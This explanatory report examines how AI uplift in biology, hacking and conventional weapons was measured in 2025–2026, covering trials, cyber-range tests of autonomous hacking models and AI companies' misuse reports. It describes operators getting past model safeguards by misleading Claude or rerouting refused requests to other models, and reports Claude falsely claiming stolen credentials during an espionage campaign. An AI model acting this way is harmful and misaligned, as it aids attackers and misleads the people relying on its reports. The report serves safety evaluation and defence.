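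Experts are harder to test because they differ so much. A recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in virology both count as experts, and random assignment in a small trial could easily put more of the experienced people in one group. A crossover design would reduce this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each would do one task with a model and a similar task without it, with half starting with the model and half without. But experts who start with the model may remember what they learned from it when they work without it, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

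A trial's rules can also make both groups unrealistic. Active Site stopped participants from asking questions on forums or emailing scientists, though a real attacker could do both under a false pretext. The trial may have overstated the model's advantage if human advice can replace some of what a model provides, or understated it if a model is most useful for finding the right people and working out what to ask them.

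### Models change faster than trials can measure them

A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial drew lessons from it in a post for METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, while a careful trial takes many weeks in the laboratory and much longer to prepare. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Participants received OpenAI's GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Hong and colleagues published their results six months later.

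The post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from product releases. Companies would still use quick benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far those benchmarks could be trusted. Researchers could also run one continuous trial, adding new participants as new models appear. The analysis by SecureBio and RAND suggests a cheaper partial solution, comparing newer models' advice with the advice participants received in 2025. This can show whether the advice has improved, but not whether novices would use it well.

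The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Such benchmarks often stop being useful within months as models improve, so the cost per year of useful results may be similar. According to METR's post, skilled staff are scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Trials of expert teams designing something new would be harder still, because researchers would have to recruit the teams, decide what counts as success and supervise more dangerous work.

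The Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to the post. It also gives researchers a baseline for interpreting later results, such as a future trial finding that models raise novices' success by 15 percentage points. But the post warns against relying on trials alone, because people may learn to use a model better or build tools around it after its release.

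The proposal for two trials a year assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. The company would need to have those safeguards ready, and according to the post, recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took months to develop. As the post acknowledges, the approach does not work for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models.

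## Tests of AI hacking, 2025 and 2026

In most tests of AI hacking, researchers give an AI agent a target and see how far it gets alone, whereas the biology trials had human participants.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

The older tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Security specialists also compete to solve them. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests. In one of the hardest of the year, it came 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle, between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. The puzzles were new, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers. It solved one of them in 35 minutes, while the median human team took almost six hours. That comparison somewhat overstates GPT-5's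 advantage, because the clock started when the organisers published the puzzle and many teams may have worked on others first. The fastest team needed only 25 minutes.

Reworr and colleagues nevertheless wrote that AI could not yet run a full operation alone, because people still had to help it link individual successes into a campaign. A puzzle tests one skill on one small system, but in a real intrusion each step depends on what the attacker gained in the previous one, and nobody tells the attacker which step comes next. Cyber ranges give the agent a whole simulated network and a final objective, which tests whether it can link the steps itself.

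Long chains are unforgiving. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and the agent gets one try at each. Its chance of finishing depends on how reliably it passes a single step:

90% per step: 0.90^32 ≈ 3%

95% per step: 0.95^32 ≈ 19%

99% per step: 0.99^32 ≈ 73%

An agent that solves nine in ten puzzles would rarely finish such an attack if it could not retry failed steps. Agents can retry, so one that often finishes is either very reliable or good at noticing and correcting its mistakes. Both qualities matter when the operator cannot correct the agent's mistakes.

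### "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

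The simulated company was an easy target. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

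AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because if the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by three or more about 18% of the time. The first success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

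The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, and the best models were still making progress at that limit. A model that fails a range might have passed with more tokens, so these scores are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot.

AISI tracks the pace of change with a separate set of short, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though it is uncertain by how much. AISI estimated that only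 six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test had no harder tasks to find the model's limit.

Other testers had the same problem. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. But he thought researchers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

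### Whether Mythos was overhyped

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair important software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

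Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index for exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

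The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In the code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl was an unusually hard test because developers had already used several AI tools to find and remove the easier flaws.

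Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws might be mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. A fair test of finding flaws would give old and new models the same budget to search the same code, and no published result in the review does that. The claim that Mythos Preview was overhyped is therefore wrong about exploits, though it remains unproven whether it is wrong about finding flaws. In August, Epoch AI's follow-up on a security incident at OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was also far above the earlier trend, so Mythos Preview was not an isolated jump.

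### The first "Critical" rating

As in biology, OpenAI's safety rules for hacking have a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
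- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack against well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors no higher than High. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to be rated at that level, and it released Astra two days later. Specialists had set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

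The companies made their 2025 biology decisions because they could not rule out that their models would give serious help, but OpenAI said that Astra did have dangerous hacking ability. Such a finding is easier to make for hacking because testers can legally attack their own copy of a real browser. The rating describes the model's ability regardless of who directs it, so OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes protections against both misuse and harmful actions that the model might take because of misalignment.

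Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, evaluated Astra for OpenAI. Its main benchmark, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges against real, current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
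| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Irregular assigned the levels by predicting each challenge's difficulty. Its predictions were only roughly right, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The totals are more informative. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models were almost equal in tests of evading detection, at 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

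Irregular also reported that Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets, meaning those with the strongest protection. This is in tension with a rating for defeating "hardened" targets, but both can be true because OpenAI's definition requires success against many well-protected systems, not the best protected ones. Neither company gives a measurable definition of "hardened", so an outsider could not use the published rules to check whether the rating was right.

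### From 100% to 39%

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop exploits for 41 known flaws in part of a web browser. OpenAI was concerned that the test's questions or answers might have appeared in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the new version.

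The score may have dropped because Astra partly remembered the older flaws, which people had had more time to write about, or because the newer flaws were harder. ExploitBench uses flaws that were known or strongly suspected to be fully exploitable by a model, and some of OpenAI's 20 may not be. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations. With only 20 flaws, a few unusually hard ones would also change the result noticeably.

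In either case, the 39% is the better guide to what an attacker could do with a newly announced flaw. That rate is still concerning, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works on the target. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Low scores can also be misleading. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, but ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the benchmark's flaws could be fully exploited under the standard settings. If OpenAI used those settings, Astra exploited about two thirds of the flaws that could be fully exploited.

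### "Zero Energy"

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed its design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices. In "The Last Ones", AISI had planted a path for the models to find. In "Zero Energy" it planted none, and gave the models only their objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models solved it in every completed run:

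| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a fault in the testing equipment. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

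A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time, so this result does not prove that the model always succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve is still far more reliable than the three in ten that had made news in April. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it had achieved the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, in an earlier comparison by AISI. Skill at following a planted path evidently did not carry over to a network without one. AISI observed the successful models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to Constantin, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

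AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other conditions that made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

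The setup error makes "Zero Energy" a poorer test of breaking in from outside. It does not explain why the two Astra models succeeded, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same error and still failed. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A 15-hour run would give a real security team time to notice and cut off the intruder, and Irregular found no progress in evading detection between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI's results do not show whether the models could stay hidden or cause damage in a live network.

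Other differences might make a real attack easier. Zorz notes that the simulated company had no real users and none of the outdated equipment that builds up in most organisations. AISI also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, more money or a skilled human guide could improve the AI's performance.

The NCSC published its own assessment the same day, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main judgements. The NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet basic government security standards. It also thought that defenders could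 probably detect such attacks, and that any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

This reading of the evidence is reasonable, because a model that can take over a network that follows many good practices can probably take over some that do not, and a small organisation may have nobody monitoring its network at night. AISI tested one simulated company, not a sample of real ones, so the share of real companies' networks that a model could take over remains a matter of judgement.

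### What an operator would have to supply

None of these tests included a human attacker, and Zorz points out that AISI did not measure how much the models could help one. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of uplift. For an operator who cannot hack, nearly all of the model's success on a network like "Zero Energy" would count as uplift. The testers gave the model little more than a goal and a connection to the network, and an operator might not need to do much more than that.

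In the biology trials, novices often failed to get the best results the models could produce. An unskilled user has fewer chances to make mistakes when an agent completes a cyberattack on its own.

An operator would still need a model that complies, either because its safeguards failed or it never had any. They would also have to choose a target, avoid arrest and turn access into money or damage, none of which the ranges test. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how AI affects beginners than about how models perform on technical tasks. It followed a novice who used AI on CTF puzzles and found that the AI made it easier to get started by helping to organise the work. The study provides evidence about learning with puzzles, but it was not a controlled trial of attacks.

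For professional hackers, the gain depends on how long they would have taken without the model. AISI has not published how long humans take to complete "Zero Energy", so nobody can calculate the time saved. But at the median price of $168, an operator could run GPT-6.2 Astra against 100 similar networks for about $17,000. Even if most of those attempts failed, a group that previously had staff for only a few targets could now try many.

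### Attack and defence

When software makers use the same models to find a flaw first, and their customers install the repair, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw anywhere. The security company Palo Alto Networks said publicly that advanced models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. In a November 2026 speech, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

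In a US government contest in 2025, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in widely used software but repaired only 11 of them without human help, as Reworr and colleagues note. Customers must then install the repairs, and until they do, a model that is good at developing exploits can help an attacker use a flaw that is already public. Slow updates therefore become more dangerous as models get better at developing exploits, which Epoch AI found was the clearest area of progress. The NCSC now advises organisations to update systems connected to the internet within hours.

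*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises why Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attack either works or fails, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from, while a defender often cannot tell whether a precaution has worked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve defensive actions and answer for the results.

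His argument is strongest for defending a live network. It applies less to searching software for flaws before release, because there a defender has the same clear signal as an attacker and can make mistakes on a test copy. AI may therefore help large software makers considerably but do much less for a hospital that runs old equipment and cannot risk an interruption.

Cost may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can concentrate theirs on a small part of it. If a given ability keeps getting cheaper, defenders will be able to check more of their systems and attackers to try more targets.

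By September 2026, software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate, and observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

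## Misuse recorded by AI companies, 2025 and 2026

AI companies can see much of what customers do with the models they host. When they find misuse, they can ban the account, and some now publish their findings. Unlike tests on cyber ranges, these reports describe real operations. But they have no control group of similar operators working without AI, so it is hard to tell from them how much AI helped.

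### An espionage campaign run mostly by a model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

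The human operators chose the targets. They later decided when to move from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept written records, so an operator could pause the work and resume it days later. The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

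Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

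A share of the work is not a measure of uplift, but it gives a rough idea of the labour saved. If people would otherwise have done everything themselves, the same staff could now handle five to ten times as many targets:

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

The true gain could be smaller, because hackers could already automate part of this work with ordinary software. It could also be larger, because the model at its peak made several requests a second, which no human team could match.

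Claude also claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors also make the logs less reliable as evidence, because a model may report a successful break-in that never happened.

According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. Outsiders could do little to check this, because Anthropic's report contained no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records.

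### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Their activities included scams, hacking, covert propaganda and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. Techzine's *OpenAI reports growing misuse of AI by states and criminals* says the operators mostly used AI to speed up methods they already had. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concern scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals. None concerns weapons, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so this does not show that nobody tried to use its models to build them.

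Google reported a more technical case in May 2026, in which several criminal groups worked together to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source system and then used AI-assisted code to exploit it, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says this was the first time the company had identified an attacker with such an exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The criminals planned to use the exploit widely. Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

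Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on records from Google's Gemini models and on the company's work for victims of attacks. This gives Google a wider view than a company that sees only its own model's users, because investigators who start from the victim's computers can find an AI-assisted attack whichever model the attacker used. However, they may have to infer that AI was involved.

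### One person and 42 targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main claim about hacking is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic argues that individuals can now sustain campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators.

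The clearest example is a French-speaking activist who worked alone in spring 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and breached at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen records.

A Russian espionage group used AI at every stage of a larger campaign. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Human operators intervened mainly to adjust the automated processes. As a state service, the group probably gained mainly speed from AI, and Anthropic warns that such a group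 could adapt its tools faster than defenders can respond.

Anthropic's evidence about this group is easier to check than its evidence about the 2025 campaign. The company published technical traces, and its attribution fits earlier public reports about a Russian group known as Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods in July.

The criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. In one attack, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says such operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

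These cases are good evidence that AI saves labour, but weaker evidence that it replaces skill. Anthropic does not establish how skilled the activist was beforehand. In a separate Chinese operation that targeted about 50 organisations, two of the operators were undergraduates, but neither was a novice. Both studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

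Anthropic also qualifies its claim by noting that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious ones. An agent that works alone can attack more victims at lower cost, but each attack is not necessarily more harmful.

### Speed, scale and depth

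In these cases, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an operator caused with AI than without it. The company looks for changes in speed, scale and depth. The three-hour takeover is an example of speed, and the theft from 200 customers is an example of scale. Depth, which is harder to measure, is roughly how far an operator can get into a target or an unfamiliar technical subject, as when criminals extract data from systems they do not understand.

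All of these observations describe what happened with AI, and the case files contain no baseline for comparison. Suppose the activist could have broken into ten of the organisations without AI. By that measure the uplift would be 1.4 times:

14 ÷ 10 = 1.4

If the activist could have broken into only one, it would be 14 times:

14 ÷ 1 = 14

The case file would be the same in both situations, so Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement of what such campaigns used to require. Experienced investigators could probably recognise a tenfold change this way, but they could easily be wrong about whether AI added 40% or nothing.

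Comparing one group before and after it adopted AI would be a better way to measure AI's effect than comparing AI users with other hackers, because early adopters may also be more ambitious or better organised. ShinyHunters already had a reputation for large thefts, so some of its recent ones might have happened without AI.

A banned operator may also switch to another company's model or an open-weight one, so Claude itself may add little to what the operator can do, even where AI as a whole adds a lot.

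### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel operations for its September report, so they "aren't typical misuse", in the company's words. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to a public catalogue of attack techniques.

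Most of these operators used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered. The autonomous campaigns in Anthropic's case studies were therefore unusual, at least until early 2026.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the operator posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. A more traditional formula multiplies the factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who has built a dangerous program but has no known victim still receives a substantial score. The score helps decide which accounts to investigate, but it does not measure damage or predict whether an attack will succeed.

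The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. In principle it could explain all of it. Suppose that 800 low-risk and 400 higher-risk accounts misuse the model in each half-year, and that the company at first catches a quarter of each:

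100 higher-risk ÷ 300 caught ≈ 33%

If it then gets better at finding serious cases and catches 64% of the higher-risk accounts, but still a quarter of the others, the share changes even though the operators have not:

256 higher-risk ÷ 456 caught ≈ 56%

According to the study, operators also shifted from building tools towards working inside victims' networks. This could reflect a real change in behaviour or better detection of serious cases. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, which adds to the uncertainty.

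An operator's technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 (1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). Guru and colleagues conclude that the operators who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. However, a person's skill is hard to judge from work done with a capable model, and Anthropic itself says that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an attack.

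The number of techniques an account used was also a poor indicator of its risk. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a system that let the model link those techniques and act on the results.

### Rockets, drones and paperwork

Anthropic's September report was its first to cover conventional weapons. It describes six cases:

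| Location | What the operator used Claude for | How far the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A field test that appears to have failed |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | A specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the control software |
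| China | Software for planning attacks on radar and air defences | Twelve versions, with a scenario set in Taiwan |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Supplier searches and tender documents |
| China | Research on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a third missile with several variants. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The operators ran several instances of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and another reviewing the code.

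Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that it could use without Claude.

The failed test is weak evidence of how useful the model was, because a rocket can fail through its motor, structure or software, and Anthropic could see only part of the programme. The group may also have learned something from the failure. The case does establish that an armed programme used a model for work that would otherwise have required engineers.

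Anthropic did not name the group. Volz (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) and McPhillips (*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*) both concluded that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Both inferred this from Anthropic's description, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In the four cases that involved developing weapons, the operators already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so any uplift Claude gave them was expert uplift. Claude could save a team months of programming or paperwork, but it did not supply rocket motors, explosives or a test site. The Russian buyer's requests were hard to police partly because each looked like ordinary office work.

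### Simulated drones

Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) alongside the case studies. It describes three tasks in which models wrote flight software for a simulated drone. The drone had to hit a vehicle, drop a load near a target, or reach a destination with unreliable satellite navigation. The models could improve their software after each test flight, up to a fixed number of flights.

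The table shows how often the drone hit the vehicle. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Parked, easily visible car | Car moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
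| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The stronger models could do the easier versions of the task, but no model consistently succeeded when the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or was surrounded by decoys. Each model had only five separate trials per setting, so small differences between models mean little. Each trial included twelve launches, but these were not independent because a model could reuse a good solution it found early.

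Dropping a load was easier. Every model placed at least 83% of its drops within five metres of a stationary target, and Kimi K3 still placed 53% within that distance when the target moved slowly. In the hardest conditions, with wind and a weaving target, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity, at 28%. Most of the models failed at navigation once satellite signals became unreliable. Opus 5 finished within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal simply dropped out, but no model succeeded on the hardest route.

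Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on tasks involved in finding people. Its guesses at where photographs had been taken were typically 37 km off, compared with 151 km for elite players of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game, in an earlier study that used different images.

Anthropic acknowledges that these tests, like other benchmarks, do not measure uplift directly, and success in a simulation does not guarantee success with a real aircraft. It still calls the results a floor, because the models worked without the internet, existing solutions or human help. A real team would have all three, but might then succeed even without AI.

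### Five scientists' projects

Unlike in the other two groups of cases, nobody knows whether the people in the five biology cases intended harm. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim that they meant to hurt anyone. All five cases involved dual-use research by people who had bypassed the company's ban on use from certain countries.

Anthropic's filters restricted the help its models gave in two cases. In May 2026, they blocked a request for help writing a grant application for "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The research was planned at a military research institute and concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. In the other case, a scientist studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters limited the scientist to Anthropic's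 weakest models, and the company judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies.

In the other three cases, Anthropic's filters blocked little of the work. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The filters did not block this, partly because the project focused on weakening a virus. In another, a scientist built a collection of animal venom components and software for improving them, and said the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. In the last, a scientist redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The filters mostly allowed the venom and toxin projects because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

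Volz's and McPhillips's headlines both say that Anthropic "blocked" possible efforts to develop biological weapons. That is accurate for the chikungunya application, but in most of the other cases Claude had given substantial help before the company banned the accounts. Even in the chikungunya case, the service used to make the request was running again within days of the ban. It sent other models the questions that Claude would refuse, and Claude later helped to edit documents from the same research.

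Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence of dual-use research by state-linked scientists who want American models, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The company also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips describes all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science.

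None of the five cases involved a novice, but novices may still be trying. A search of state institutions will mainly find professionals, and filters may stop a novice who openly asks for a weapon before there is much for investigators to study. The cases also do not show what the newest models would add, because none of the biology, weapons or hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

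### How biosecurity experts read the cases

Two former US officials reviewed the biology cases before publication. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, Volz reports. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

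Both went further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found such work at a military institution concerning.

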